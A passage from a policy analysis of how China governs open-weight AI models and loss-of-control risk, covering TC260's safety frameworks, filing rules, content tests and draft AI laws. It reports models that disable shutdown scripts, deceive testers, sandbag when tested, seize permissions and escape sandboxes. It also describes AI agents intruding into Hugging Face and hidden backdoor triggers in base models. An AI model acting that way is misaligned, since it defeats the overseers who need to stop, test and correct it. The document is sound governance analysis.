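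The doctrine makes it hard for an official to defend a ban on open weights by citing risks alone, or a release by citing economic benefits alone. It also favours measures that reduce a risk without giving up the technology. Webster gives the example of biological weapons. If officials came to fear that open models would help someone create a pathogen, they could require developers to remove key information from training data or train the models to refuse dangerous requests. Those measures might not work well enough once people can modify the weights, but officials could still decide that they were enough for China.

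Equal emphasis is much less useful when officials have to choose. Suppose a new model would win millions of foreign users but also help hackers find flaws in Chinese power stations. Under the doctrine, officials should consider both effects, but it does not specify how much risk to accept or which ministry should decide.

The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that Chinese developers promote open-weight models partly because cybersecurity teams can inspect and adapt them. Hugging Face used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to analyse an intrusion by escaped OpenAI agents in July 2026, after more restricted American models proved less useful. In September, State Security Minister Chen Yixin warned that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure. His warning could justify either keeping equally capable Chinese models away from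 attackers or giving Chinese defenders better models.

The doctrine sets no threshold for restricting open releases. Webster expects officials to restrict them only when the risks they cannot reduce outweigh the economic and reputational benefits. He doubts that political dissent will lead to restrictions, because the state already monitors the platforms dissidents would need to reach people. He considers a cyberattack a more plausible cause, especially if the world blamed a Chinese model for a catastrophe. Even then, much would depend on whether attackers had the expertise and computing power to use the model well.

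Webster adds that trailing the United States may give Beijing some time. He cites a Silicon Valley consensus that leading open Chinese models are roughly six months behind the best American ones. If AI proves dangerous in an unexpected way, American companies will probably find out first, and Chinese officials could then block the release of similar models. This plan would be risky if the gap closed, or if a Chinese model developed a different problem first. Webster's account is a set of hypotheses based on conversations with experts and on what the government has allowed so far. No Chinese leader has announced such a plan.

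### From speeches to decisions

Speeches like Xi's show what the leadership considers important and which language officials can safely use. After July 2026, officials could quote Xi to argue for either stricter tests or more open-source projects. Legislation may also follow. At a UN meeting in August, Sun Xiaobo, the Foreign Ministry's AI coordinator, said China was accelerating research into a broader AI law.

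Xi continued to promote both aims, in nearly the same language, after the Ministry of Commerce proposed restricting some exports of model weights. On 19 November he told Donald Trump in Shenzhen that their countries should ensure that AI always stayed under human control, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, which cites the state news agency Xinhua. Boston 25 News' *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* reports that he urged Asia-Pacific leaders the same day to support open trade and technology development.

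Xi's speech gives little indication of when the government will intervene. He did not name a test score or type of harm that would trigger intervention, or an agency that would be responsible for it. The companies may not have known what to expect either. At the Shanghai conference, the leaders of Chinese AI labs told Graylin that the government was not pressing them to stop publishing weights, but Reuters and the Financial Times reported that month that officials were considering restrictions on advanced models.

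Graylin and colleagues offer three possible explanations: the labs did not yet know about the plans, officials disagreed, or the restrictions would not end open releases altogether. The first is unlikely for Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu if the ministry had already called them in. The October proposal fits the third because it focuses on the most advanced models.

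## What do China's AI safety frameworks say about open models and loss of control?

The AI Safety Governance Framework is official Chinese guidance on AI risks and how to reduce them. TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee under the CAC, has published a new version every September since 2024. In the first version, TC260 recommended open source as a way to secure China's supply of technology. By the third, it also warned that nobody can repair every copy of an open model. The framework used to present loss of control as a future scenario, but it now describes things that models have already done.

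The remedies have changed less, and many of them assume that a company still runs the model it built. None of the three versions binds companies, but TC260 draws on them when it writes technical standards.

| Version | Open models | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2024) | Recommends open source for supply-chain security; warns that flaws can spread when companies reuse models | A future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control |
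| 2.0 (September 2025) | Flaws can spread from open base models, and criminals can train malicious models more easily | New principle on preventing loss of control; circuit breakers and a human final decision |
| 3.0 (September 2026) | Users can remove safeguards, and nobody can update every copy | Some models have resisted shutdown or deceived testers; AI must always remain under human control |

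### Open models: from remedy to risk

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) covers open source under supply-chain security. It recommends making AI technologies available "under open-source terms" and developing chips, frameworks and software jointly. The worry was that "certain countries" would use export restrictions to cut off supplies, which is hard to do with software that everyone may copy.

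One risk in the 2024 text applies to open models, although TC260 did not single them out. Many companies adapt a foundation model, a large general-purpose model, instead of training their own, and the models they build can inherit its security flaws. TC260 also warned that attackers might steal a model's parameters, which is a problem only for companies that keep them secret.

TC260 addressed open models directly in version 2.0 of its AI safety framework. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls this the first authoritative discussion of the risks of open weights and links it to the rapid spread of open models from Chinese developers.

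The 2025 version extends the earlier warning about inherited flaws to open base models. If a developer publishes a model with a hidden weakness, such as a phrase that makes it ignore its safety training, anyone who adapts the model copies the weakness too, probably without noticing. A single flaw in a base model as widely adapted as Alibaba's Qwen could spread to many other models.

TC260 also warned that open-source foundation models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'". A criminal group that cannot afford to train a capable model can download one and train it further for fraud or hacking. A better security check might catch the hidden weakness in the first case, but it would not prevent this misuse, because the criminals can start from a model with no flaws.

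TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) covers both closed and open models under the heading of unreliable safety mechanisms. The developer of a closed model designs its safeguards alone. The rules are opaque and hard for outsiders to audit, users cannot adjust them, and the safeguards may misjudge how the model is being used. With an open model, people may remove, weaken or bypass the safeguards, and no one can update or repair all copies at once.

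One of TC260's criticisms of closed models is that users cannot adjust their safeguards, but it also criticises open models because users can weaken theirs. A hospital might need to adjust a model that refuses legitimate questions about poisons, but a poisoner could make the same adjustment. TC260 does not say which kind of model is safer.

The faults of a closed model are also easier to fix. Its developer can let auditors in later or rewrite a bad rule, whereas no developer can make anyone install a correction to an open model.

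TC260's criticism of closed models applies mainly to American companies. The Straits Times notes that Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish the weights of their leading models, while Chinese developers have increasingly promoted open ones. The criticism would also apply to the models that ByteDance and Alibaba have kept closed.

TC260 lists the spread of hacking ability separately from its remarks on open models. It warns that attackers can now use ordinary language to direct complex cyberattacks, and can build and distribute autonomous cyberweapons. Webster considered a cyberattack a plausible reason for Beijing to restrict open releases, so this warning may matter more for open weights than TC260's remarks on open models.

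### Loss of control: from the future to the present

TC260's 2024 framework listed loss of control last among the risks, under "ethical risks". That item's heading placed the risk "in the future". TC260 described it in one sentence, about an AI that acquires outside resources, replicates itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and tries to seize control from humans.

In its table matching risks to technical measures, TC260 assigned only one measure to this risk: AI systems in government, critical infrastructure and fields that affect public safety should have efficient emergency controls. Such controls could stop a faulty traffic system but would do little about a system that had already copied itself to other computers. TC260 separately told users in these fields to keep AI under human control and to be able to switch quickly to manual methods.

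The 2024 text had four governance principles, none of them about loss of control. Version 2.0 added one on preventing it. According to Sheehan and Singer, a new appendix on trustworthy AI listed human control first. The appendix said people should "retain the final decision-making authority" at critical stages of an AI system. For extreme situations, TC260 suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control".

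A human final decision comes before an action, as when a doctor must approve a treatment that an AI system recommends. A circuit breaker or stop button halts the system after something has started to go wrong. Either can work on an open-weight model, but only if whoever runs the copy installs it and wants to use it, because the original developer cannot operate these controls on someone else's computer.

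Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important changes in Framework 2.0, and wrote in an official explainer that it brought existential risks into policy. Sheehan and Singer quote him with some caution because such explainers are an imperfect guide to future regulation. They add that the leadership also has a political reason to worry, since AI that escaped human control would escape the Party's control too.

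By 2026, the concern had become more immediate. TC260 lists unexpected model behaviour among the "inherent" risks of AI, its term for technical defects in models, algorithms, data and computing systems. It warns that a model pursuing a task may break rules, take system permissions and resources without authorisation, deceive testers, hide its abilities or refuse a user's instructions. Arcesati had suspected that when Xi spoke of "inherent" risks in July, he meant flaws in the design of models, and TC260's use of the term supports her reading.

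A box in the text gives examples that TC260 attributes to industry reports, without naming any models. Some models altered or disabled the shutdown script so they could continue their tasks after a user ordered them to shut down. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. Models have also escaped isolated test environments and broken into real outside systems to improve their scores. The last example resembles the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face.

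These examples weaken the remedy from 2.0, because one-click control is of little use if the model can edit the program that runs it. TC260 acknowledges that such behaviour poses new problems for interrupting AI systems and for the validity of safety tests. An operator would need to put the switch where the model cannot reach it, such as in the hardware or in a separate system that controls the model's network access.

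Chinese officials had been voicing the same concern. On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that bypass test environments and attack real systems, according to The Straits Times. Researchers said a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, also bypassed a test environment at the UK AI Security Institute in August, a few weeks after Moonshot put its weights online.

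TC260 still lists escape from human control, an older and more speculative fear, among AI's possible "secondary" risks, alongside effects on society, culture and the environment. In the preface to version 3.0, it says AI has begun to show signs of accelerating self-improvement and asks whether the speed and direction of that progress might exceed what people can foresee and control. It also wants research towards common guidelines for catastrophic risks, and promises timely action against dangers to human survival. In 2024 the equivalent promise covered only national security, the public interest and individual rights.

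TC260's 2026 technical guidance came only two months after Xi's July speech. Its principle on loss of control repeats his list of safeguards and then his demand for human control, in the same order. The guidance adds a specific concern about agents whose behaviour gets out of control, and includes an appendix on managing them.

### How the frameworks grade risk

In 2024, TC260 wanted officials to classify AI systems by their features, functions and uses, but offered no scale for doing so. Version 2.0 introduced one. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards, lists five levels: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. A system's level depends on three factors:

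- its level of intelligence;
- the application, meaning what people use it for;
- the scale on which they use it.

TC260 keeps these factors in version 3.0 and recommends measures to match the resulting level. Sheehan and Singer describe the 2025 scheme as high-level and "a bit bureaucratic". Sector regulators, such as those for health or finance, are supposed to fill in the details.

Suppose a hospital group downloads an open-weight model and uses it to answer visitors' questions about parking at one clinic. A health regulator would probably rate the risk as low, because the model takes no action, a wrong answer would delay someone by only a few minutes, and the system serves a single building.

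The group then connects the same model to software tools and lets it set the order in which doctors see emergency patients at 300 hospitals. The system now plans and acts, its mistakes can kill people, and a single flaw could affect patients across the country. The regulator might rate this use as major or even extremely serious. It could then require a doctor's approval for each decision, a stop control outside the model, and staff who can run the queue by hand if the system fails.

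The weights are the same in both cases, and only their use differs. The scheme therefore makes sense for hospitals but is awkward for a company deciding whether to publish a model. At release, the company can measure the model's abilities but can only guess how others will use it and how widely. Judging the model by its intended use would miss the hacker, while assuming the worst use could put almost any capable model near the top of the scale.

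A 2024 proposal from TC260 suits open releases better. It called for registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities reach a certain threshold, as well as systems in particular sectors. An official can check a capability threshold before publication without knowing who the users will be. However, TC260 did not set the threshold. It also described a duty to keep systems safe throughout their life cycle, which a developer could hardly fulfil for copies it does not control.

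### What the remedies do for open models

Several of the 2024 remedies work only for a model that runs as a service, because developers can't apply them to copies that other people run once the weights are public. TC260 advised companies to cut features that people might abuse, trace the end use of AI systems to stop weapons development, and reserve the right to end a service when a customer misuses it. It also wanted commercial versions to be able to revert to earlier ones.

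The 2025 version listed the dangers of open models but offered little to counter them. Its specific measure was to strengthen the assessment of how security flaws spread from foundation and open-source models. Sheehan and Singer found this unsatisfying, but they thought it significant that the framework acknowledged people might misuse open models. An assessment might find a hidden flaw in a base model before thousands of companies copy the model. It would not stop criminals from retraining a sound model, and the measure leaves open what a developer should do if the assessment finds a problem.

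The most useful measure for open-weight models is to keep sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of training. TC260 gave developers this advice in 2024, before the discussion of open weights, and Sheehan and Singer report the same advice in version 2.0 of the framework. Further training can undo a model's refusals, but missing knowledge is harder to restore because the user has to find the data and teach it to the model. The method works less well for hacking, because a model that can find and repair flaws in software has much of the knowledge needed to exploit them.

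Version 3.0 appears to go further. 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) reproduces a Chinese state television interview about it. The interviewer said that the new version strengthens security in the open-source ecosystem and supply chain, and that it draws "red lines" by specifying prohibited acts in the downloading and use of open models, but did not list those acts. Wen Yuheng, the law professor on the programme, replied more generally that safety measures should be tightened when developers discover a higher risk and loosened when the risk is lower.

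China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), an English version of the interview, mentions open-source and supply-chain safety but leaves out the prohibited acts, so foreign readers who rely on it would miss the most concrete new point about open models.

On this evidence, version 3.0 improves on 2.0. TC260 now identifies the central difficulty, which is that users can remove safeguards and developers cannot repair every copy. A list of prohibited acts also gives companies and users more specific guidance than advice to assess flaws. But the framework is non-binding, so its prohibitions carry no penalty of their own. A regulator could punish someone in China if another law applied. Users in other countries would have no reason to obey the framework and might not know it exists.

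Prohibitions on users also do not solve the update problem. Wen's approach of tightening measures as risks emerge works for a service that the developer can change, but with an open model the developer can tighten only the next release. TC260's first principle has the same problem because it allows new technologies room for mistakes and correction, using regulatory "sandboxes" in which companies can test them under controlled conditions. A sandbox could help if the company tests the model there before publishing it, but after publication there may be no way to correct a mistake.

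"Open-source security" can also mean protecting China's own supply of open-source tools, which the government is trying to do through the onshoring and standardisation that China Policy describes. Protecting that supply would not stop a hacker abroad from using a Chinese model. TC260 repeated in 2026 its 2024 complaint about foreign export controls, and it lists interruptions in the supply of chips, software, tools and services as an inherent risk of AI.

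### How framework text becomes a standard

A framework has no legal force when it is published. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* translates the CAC's announcement of version 2.0, which describes the framework as a "technical document" of TC260. The newsletter argues that by 2025 the CAC had slowed its work on binding AI laws and kept its influence through these annual updates.

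TC260 then decides which standards it needs to put the guidance into practice. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0 of the framework, it released a draft plan of existing and future AI safety standards. Some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by October. Ten days after publishing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard on classifying and grading AI risks. Sheehan and Singer compare the framework with the AI risk guidance of the US standards institute NIST, but expect China to turn its version into standards and regulation much faster.

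Sector regulators can adapt a national standard to their own fields, and companies then apply those rules to their products. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean opinion column, describes this process in the 2026 version, where the framework leads to a national standard, then to sector rules, and then to a company's own grading. The column presents the five risk levels as new, although they date from 2025. In the hospital example, TC260 would write the general grading method, health officials would decide what counts as a major risk in an emergency ward, and the hospital group would grade its own system.

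A standard that TC260 writes this way may still be only a recommendation. However, the authorities have begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for AI agents. Brian Tse of the research group Concordia AI says it would be the first of its kind in the world, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

Companies may have reason to follow the framework even before then. Wen calls it a yardstick for regulators supervising companies, and thinks following it also helps companies win users' trust. If he is right, the framework has more influence in practice than its formal status suggests, at least on companies that need the CAC's approval for other things.

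Standards are developing faster for some risks than for others. The first ones covered content labelling, which the CAC has regulated for years. The grading standard covers applications rather than the release of weights. Neither the labelling standards nor the grading standard specifies whether a company may publish a powerful model.

In the 2024 text, TC260 wrote that the "external provision of AI models and algorithms should comply with export control requirements", a line that looks more significant after the events of October 2026. The line created no new controls, and there is no evidence that it led to the Ministry of Commerce's proposal two years later. But it shows that technical officials already thought China might restrict exports of models, in the same document that recommended open source.

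### Whether the audience is domestic or foreign

The frameworks' passages on human control may be diplomacy if TC260 writes mainly for foreigners, but they are more likely to become standards if it writes for Chinese ministries and companies.

There is good evidence that the frameworks are meant partly for a foreign audience. TC260 issued the first version to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, and it publishes an official English text with each version. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025), published in the state-run Science and Technology Daily, presented version 2.0 as guidance for the world. Hong told China Daily that the framework's measures matched international practice, and compared its approach to labelling AI-generated content with those of the United States and the European Union.

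Version 3.0 has an even more international tone. TC260 gives a prominent role to WAICO, the organisation China founded in July, and hopes for a global governance framework with broad support. According to OhmyNews, the appendix on trustworthy AI also includes respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides. These points are aimed at other governments, particularly those under pressure to choose between Chinese and American technology, and offer software engineers little practical guidance.

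On 15 September, a day after the new version of the framework was released, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun cited it when journalists asked about warnings from American AI researchers, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). He said that countries should promptly strengthen safeguards to keep AI from getting out of control, and offered the framework as evidence of what China was doing.

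The evidence that the framework is meant for a domestic audience comes more from how officials produce and use it. TC260 has launched all three versions during China's annual cybersecurity week. In 2025 that was a week before meetings at the UN General Assembly, where China presented a different AI initiative. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names a research academy and a technical centre of the CAC among the drafters of the latest version, along with other institutes and companies. Alibaba and Huawei contributed to 2.0. Companies and agencies that help write the guidance are well placed to turn it into standards.

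Sheehan and Singer concluded in 2025 that the framework was mainly domestic, chiefly because the first version had already produced Chinese standards. The diplomatic additions in 3.0 do not overturn that judgement. Foreign governments have little use for a five-level grading scheme that Chinese sector regulators must complete, or for advice on how a Chinese company should test its next release. But the passages on human control are useful to both foreign and domestic audiences. Diplomats can quote them, and standards committees can try to work out where a shutdown switch should go.

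## What does Chinese law require of an open-weight model today?

Chinese law regulates public AI services much more closely than the release of a model's weights. A company does not appear to need the CAC's approval under the rules on generative AI just to upload weights. If it uses those weights to run a public chatbot in China, it must assess the chatbot's security and file it with the CAC. Scholars have drafted broader AI laws, but the legislature has not published a draft of its own.

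### Public services and published weights

The main rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the CAC and six other central government bodies issued in July 2023. They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China, whether through an app, an API or "other means". Companies, universities and other organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public are exempt.

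The CAC made this exemption explicit after receiving public comments on its April 2023 draft. In July 2023, the Chinese law firm Han Kun wrote that the change greatly reduced the burden on companies still developing a model and reassured those that wanted AI only for internal work. For example, a bank can download an open-weight model and let its staff use it to summarise loan files. If the bank puts the same model on its website to answer the public's questions, the Measures apply.

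Services for users outside China are also exempt, according to China Briefing's *How to Interpret China’s First Effort to Regulate Generative AI Measures*. If a foreign service reaches Chinese users and breaks the rules, the CAC can ask other authorities to take "technical measures" against it, which in practice means blocking it.

Weights do not generate anything until someone runs them, so a developer that only publishes them for download appears not to have offered a service to the public. That would put it outside the Measures. This is an inference, because the text does not mention open source or published weights. A regulator could cite the words "other means" to cover uploads, although they refer to ways of providing a service.

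The exemption matters less for labs that also run a chatbot or API in China. DeepSeek's service, for example, is on the CAC's filing registry, as Jernite and colleagues note. In training its model, such a service provider must use lawfully obtained data, respect intellectual property and have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal information. These duties depend on the lab offering the service, and it could close its chatbot, cancel the filing and leave the weights online.

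A lab that offers no public service still has to obey other laws, including the Personal Information Protection Law if its training data contain personal information. Legal 500 describes trial rules on AI ethics review that have been in effect since March 2026. They require an organisation's own ethics committee to review most of its AI activities, and may require outside experts to review riskier work, such as models with a significant impact on public opinion. These rules could apply to a lab before it publishes anything. However, a committee inside the lab is a weaker check than a regulator, especially if the lab is in a hurry to publish.

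### Filing a public service

A public service needs a security assessment and a filing if it has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The phrase is broad. Jernite and colleagues list chatbots, search engines, large content platforms and shopping apps among the services it covers. A company may have to deal with four procedures, which Guantao's *一文浅析用户部署或使用DeepSeek等大模型AI需要注意的法律问题*, a law firm's guide to deploying models like DeepSeek's, and a guide from the Guangzhou city government help to separate:

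- In the security assessment, the company tests its training data and the model's answers, then reports the results.
- For the algorithm filing, it describes the algorithm and its uses through a CAC website within ten working days of starting the service.
- For the generative AI filing, often called "large-model filing", it applies to the provincial office of the CAC, which passes the application up to the national CAC.
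- Registration replaces the generative AI filing for a service that directly calls a model which someone has already filed. The local or provincial office handles it.

The generative AI filing is the most demanding. According to Jernite and colleagues, developers must disclose the model's size and architecture, document the sources of the training data and show that they had the right to use it. They must also explain how they filtered the data, report the ratio of domestic to foreign material and test the model on a standard set of politically sensitive questions.

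A company that needs a generative AI filing has to complete it before launching, although the word "filing" suggests that the company only informs the regulator. Han Kun (2026) calls the filing an "identity card" for generative AI services and a threshold for entering the market. Investors now check for it before they put money into an AI company.

China Policy reports that by the end of 2025, companies had filed 748 generative AI services and registered another 435 applications. About 60% of the filings and three quarters of the registrations were made that year. AppInChina, a firm that helps foreign developers enter the Chinese market, reports 598 registrations by 30 June 2026 in *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration*.

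The authorities act against companies that skip these steps. In the first half of 2024, regulators in Chongqing ordered the operators of several websites to stop offering generative AI services that had not passed an assessment, according to Guantao. One of the operators they summoned was a small local studio that had been offering ChatGPT. A leading app store also removed nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps in July 2023, telling developers that they lacked the permits to operate in China, according to Han Kun. The CAC made missing filings one target of a nationwide campaign in April 2026, according to Legal 500, and opened a website in June where the public can report violations.

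None of these cases involved a company that had only published weights. The missing permit was always for a service.

### What the tests measure

Companies preparing for a filing can use GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), a recommended national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025. TC260 wrote it mainly for services that could influence public opinion. Companies have good reason to follow it because regulators can use it when they evaluate a filing.

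The list covers 31 risks in five groups. The first group is content that violates "socialist core values", such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system or harm to the national image. The next three are discrimination, commercial violations such as leaking trade secrets, and infringements of other people's rights. The last is answers that are too inaccurate or unhelpful for sensitive uses such as medicine and finance.

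The main numerical tests are these:

- The company may not collect or use data from a source if more than 5% of the sampled content is illegal or "unhealthy".
- At least 90% of the model's sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. The suggested sample is at least 1,000 questions, so up to 100 answers could fail.
- The model should refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it is supposed to answer. The suggested sample for each test is at least 300 questions.

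A model that avoids every sensitive subject would fail the last test, because the questions it should answer must include some about China's political system, history, culture and "heroic martyrs".

The 90% test applies to the model's own output, before any other software processes it. On a strict reading, a company cannot pass by adding a keyword filter to a model that would otherwise fail, and has to choose one that already passes or retrain one. Chinese labs therefore have a commercial reason to build content controls into their weights before publishing them, since a model that already passes is more useful to companies in China. The content rules can thus affect an open-weight model even though they do not regulate its release.

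GB/T 45654 also has a section on models that run on a user's own device. The service provider must have users activate the service through official channels. It must also send security updates whenever the device is online, repair flaws promptly, and remind users who have not updated for a long time. These precautions are sensible for a phone maker that installs a model on its phones, but a lab that publishes weights for download cannot take them.

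None of the 31 risks in the 2025 standard concerns an AI system escaping human control. An earlier TC260 document, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (TC260-003, 2024), told companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. The 2025 standard has no such passage, so a company can meet it without testing for the dangers that dominate the latest AI Safety Governance Framework. Other rules cover human control of AI agents.

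### Does the base model need a filing?

TC260-003 allowed for stronger regulatory control over open models by saying that a company building its service on someone else's foundation model should use one already filed with the authorities. It was only a technical document, but companies were to follow its assessment method and submit the resulting report when they filed.

This demand could have given the CAC indirect control over open-weight models. If a lab had published a powerful model without filing it, the CAC could have rejected applications from chatbot companies that used it. That would have left the model with no lawful public use in China, without the CAC needing to ban its release. The demand would also have kept out foreign open-weight models whose developers offered no service in China and so had no reason to file there. It would not have restricted users abroad.

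GB/T 45654 does not include this requirement. Its drafters based it on TC260-003, which does, so they presumably left the requirement out on purpose. Under GB/T 45654, a company "should" publicly disclose its use of foundation models, but assessors treat this as optional.

The national standard no longer includes a written condition that companies use a filed model, but choosing one still saves work in the filing procedure. According to the Guangzhou guide, a company can use the registration route if its service directly calls a filed model. Guantao reports the same arrangement in Shanghai. A company that builds on an unfiled model has to go through the full filing itself.

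Regulators may still expect companies to build on a filed model. The Measures are binding and require companies to use foundation models "that have lawful sources", but they do not define the phrase. An official could read it to mean a filed model, or just one that the company did not steal. In May 2026, Peking University was using a form that asked staff and students who had fine-tuned a model whether the original was Chinese or foreign, whether it was free and open source, and whether it had a filing number. The form included a box for "no", so the university at least allowed for the possibility of an unfiled model. The form is a university record and not a legal requirement, but it suggests that a cautious institution thinks it might have to explain which models its people build on.

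### One model, three companies

Suppose a Chinese lab publishes a model's weights and offers no service of its own. A software firm downloads the weights, trains the model further on medical texts and publishes the new version. A health company then uses that version to run a chatbot for the Chinese public. The table shows where the AI service rules impose duties.

| Step | Who acts | Duty under the AI service rules |
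|---|---|---|
| 1. Publishing the original weights | The lab | No assessment or filing for the upload |
| 2. Fine-tuning the model and publishing the result | The software firm | No assessment or filing, as long as it offers no public service |
| 3. Launching the chatbot | The health company | Security assessment, algorithm filing and generative AI filing |
| 4. Running the chatbot | The health company | User agreements, content labels, privacy protection and a complaints channel |
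| 5. Responding to an illegal answer | The health company | Stop the content, correct the model and report to the authorities |
| 6. Running a copy abroad for foreign users | Anyone | None |

The health company bears nearly all the duties, although it had the least to do with building the model. This is practical in one respect, because the company sees what users ask and what the chatbot answers and can intervene. The Measures also require it to correct faults by retraining the model. Open weights let it do this without the lab's help, which makes it easier for the company to control its own service.

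They also make the filing harder. The health company has to document the training data, but leading Chinese labs that publish weights usually keep their data private. The company can ask the software firm for a list of the medical texts, but only the lab knows what went into the original model. If the lab had filed its own service, the CAC would already have much of this information. That may be one reason the authorities make things easier for companies that call a filed model.

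Registration would probably not be enough even if the lab had filed its model. According to AppInChina, registration covers services that directly call a filed model "through an API interface or another method". Running an unaltered copy on the health company's own server might count as another method. The company would find it harder to argue that a medical model with new weights is still the model the lab filed.

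If the software firm hosted the model for the health company under contract, it would probably have to file its algorithms too. Separate rules require this of companies that give technical support to synthetic media services, as Guantao explains. The lab fits that description poorly, since it only published the model's weights and may never have heard of the other two companies.

The uneven split of duties becomes a problem when the original weights are flawed. If the health company discovers a hidden weakness of the kind TC260 warned about in 2025, it must fix its own chatbot and report any illegal content. But the AI service rules do not require the lab to publish a corrected version, the software firm to warn its other users, or anyone to trace the copies, so a fourth company could download the flawed weights the next day.

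Someone who runs a copy at home and shares nothing with the public doesn't have to make a filing either. Criminal law would apply if they used it for fraud, but the authorities would probably learn of the model only after the fraud.

### What hosting platforms must do

Sites that host models are easier to supervise than the people who download them. According to China Policy, the CAC has extended its Qinglang ("clear and bright") campaigns, which began as drives to clean up online content, to open-source communities. The authorities can penalise a host that fails to verify users' identities, maintain emergency procedures or promptly remove problematic datasets and models.

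These are the closest the domestic rules come to controlling published weights. If a dangerous model appeared on Alibaba's ModelScope, officials could have it taken down within hours and would probably know who had uploaded it, but people who had already downloaded it would keep their copies. The number of those copies would depend heavily on how quickly the model was taken down and on its size, since a model of more than a terabyte spreads more slowly than a small one.

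The CAC also cannot use these campaigns to penalise American sites such as Hugging Face, where Moonshot published Kimi K3, as it can Chinese ones. Officials could press a Chinese lab to delete its own page on the site, but other users could upload the model again. The campaigns therefore cannot reach many of the most popular Chinese releases.

It is unclear how strictly the CAC enforces these duties. China Policy gives no example of a model that a host had to remove, and the word "problematic" leaves officials plenty of discretion. It could cover both a model trained to write pornography and one that is good at hacking.

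Copyright law gives platforms a separate reason to be careful. In a case about the superhero Ultraman, a Hangzhou court held that an AI platform can share liability for infringement if it profits from the infringement without taking reasonable steps to review and manage it, according to Legal 500. A host that earns money from users' models might face similar claims. Copyright owners have an obvious reason to sue, but no particular person or company has the same reason to sue over a model that makes cyberattacks easier.

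More detailed rules for hosts may follow. A group that includes OpenAtom and Alibaba Cloud is drafting a standard on technical requirements for open-source model platforms. As is common in China, companies that would have to follow the standard are helping to write it. A voluntary standard on open-source licences, GB/T 44272-2024, has been in force since March 2025. It helps buyers work out what a licence requires of them and whether it is compatible with other licences.

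Finance has had its own rules since January 2024, when the central bank issued three standards on how financial institutions manage and evaluate open-source software. China Policy expects other sectors to get their own rules too. A bank could then face stricter conditions for using an open model than a games company would, even if the lab that published the model faced none.

### The AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law

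The Cybersecurity Law, which ranks above the Interim Measures, has also addressed AI since 1 January 2026. Under its new Article 20, the state is to support AI innovation while strengthening ethical governance, risk prevention and security supervision. Legal 500 considers this an important step because it gives regulators a statutory basis for further AI rules. But Article 20 sets no detailed duties for companies, so it does not change what a lab has to do before publishing weights.

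Article 20 could matter more later, because the CAC could cite it to require safety tests before powerful models are published. Opponents of such a rule could cite the article's support for innovation.

The higher penalties in the amended law, noted by the Jamestown Foundation, have a more immediate effect. Regulators punish violations of the Measures under the Cybersecurity Law and other applicable statutes. If none applies, they can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order it to correct the problem. They can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. Heavier fines increase the penalty for running an unfiled chatbot, but they do not create one for publishing weights where no rule prohibits it.

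### Two scholarly drafts and no official bill

Existing Chinese law leaves largely open whether a developer is responsible for what others do with its weights, though a comprehensive AI law could settle this. Legal 500 reports that the Hangzhou Internet Court treated generative AI as a service in China's first case about an AI system's false statements. This gives an injured user a reason to pursue the chatbot's operator, but does little to clarify whether a lab that supplied no service is liable.

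Two groups of scholars have drafted AI laws. A team under Zhou Hui at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wrote the Model AI Law. The other, the scholars' draft, comes from the China University of Political Science and Law, where Zhang Linghan directs the Institute of AI Law. Both would reduce liability for open-source developers, but the regulatory systems they propose are rather different.

| | Model AI Law | Scholars' draft |
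|---|---|---|
| Institution | Chinese Academy of Social Sciences | China University of Political Science and Law |
| Main approach | A dedicated AI regulator and licences for high-risk activities | Duties that increase with risk and a fuller set of liability rules |
| Powerful models | Separate obligations for foundation models | Stricter governance of advanced systems |
| Legal status | None | None |

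Under the Model AI Law, the regulator could refuse a licence for a high-risk activity before any harm occurred. If publishing a very capable model counted as such an activity, the developer would need permission however much the law reduced its liability. The scholars' draft relies more on liability, so reducing it for open-source developers would do more to weaken their incentive to be careful.

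The case for leniency is that making a lab pay for harm it cannot prevent would be unfair and might lead it to stop publishing models. For example, once a health company has retrained a model and connected it to patients, the original lab can neither see nor stop a bad answer. Small developers would suffer most from liability because they cannot afford lawyers or insurance. China Policy similarly warns that heavy compliance duties under existing rules fall hardest on the small firms that open source was supposed to help.

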